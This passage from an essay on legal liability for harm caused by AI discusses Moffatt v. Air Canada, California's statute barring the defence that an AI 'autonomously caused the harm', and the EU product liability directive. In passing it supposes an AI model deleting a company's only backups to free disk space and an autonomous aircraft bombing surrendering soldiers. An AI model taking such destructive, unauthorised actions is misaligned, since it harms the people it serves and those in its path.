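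In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. News reports later attributed the phrase to Air Canada, but it is Rivers's own characterization of the airline's argument.

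Rivers found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure it was accurate. The second finding matters more, because it would apply however independent the chatbot was. If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would almost certainly still have had to pay, even though the clerk was a separate person who could choose what to say. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a message to a mailing list of lawyers, warned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision is a clear example of a tribunal rejecting the defence, but it does not bind other courts.

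### A defence that California has ruled out

California has since ruled the defence out by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, people who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend themselves in a civil case by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the state assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0 and that it became law in October 2025. It has applied since January 2026.

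The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the vote, reports no known case in which a defendant succeeded by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It cites Air Canada as a defendant that tried. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet worried that the bill might exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or entities.

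The statute does not make developers liable for everything their systems do. In a California court, the developers of the imaginary model that deletes a company's only backups to free disk space could not argue that they owe nothing because the model chose to delete the files. They could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion, although that would be difficult if they had let the model delete files without asking anyone. Reben reasons from "I could not predict it" to "so it decided". A defendant in California may still argue the first part, though it may not succeed, but can no longer use the second to escape liability.

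European law makes the same separation. A 2024 European Union directive on defective products, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to write into national law, counts software as a product. Its preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm the behaviour causes. This almost directly answers Matthias, who thought such behaviour took control away from the manufacturer. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers, among other things, its ability to learn, so if the product learns something harmful, that can count against the manufacturer.

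A court can also divide responsibility among humans without giving the machine a share. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned one third of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla and two thirds to the driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone.

### Whether the law denies that machines choose

A law can bar a defence without implying that the claim behind it is false. In most places, a man who has sex with a child cannot defend himself by saying that the child agreed, even if the child did. California's statute likewise prevents a developer or user from avoiding liability by asserting that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but it leaves open whether an AI system ever does.

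Rivers comes closer to denying that the machine chose anything, since he describes the chatbot as just a part of the website. But he did not have to settle whether it made choices, and he heard no evidence about how it worked. The rules on employees, dogs and children already make people pay for harm that someone or something else chose to do. Such rulings are therefore not evidence that machines cannot choose, and proving that they can would not free their makers from liability.

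The question could matter in law again if legislators allowed machines to own property and be sued. An injured person could then sue the machine, and its makers would have a strong incentive to prove that the choice was the machine's own. The Senate analysis quotes the lawyer Michael Duffy, who warns against such developments because companies that had profited from AI might escape liability for the harm it did.

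Payment also gives victims less than Sparrow thinks they deserve. He says that relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. A court could make the officer who sent the aircraft answer for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers. But if the aircraft bombed them because guarding prisoners would have been too great a military burden, the officer could not honestly give that as his own reason, and the relatives would have to look to the machine for an explanation.
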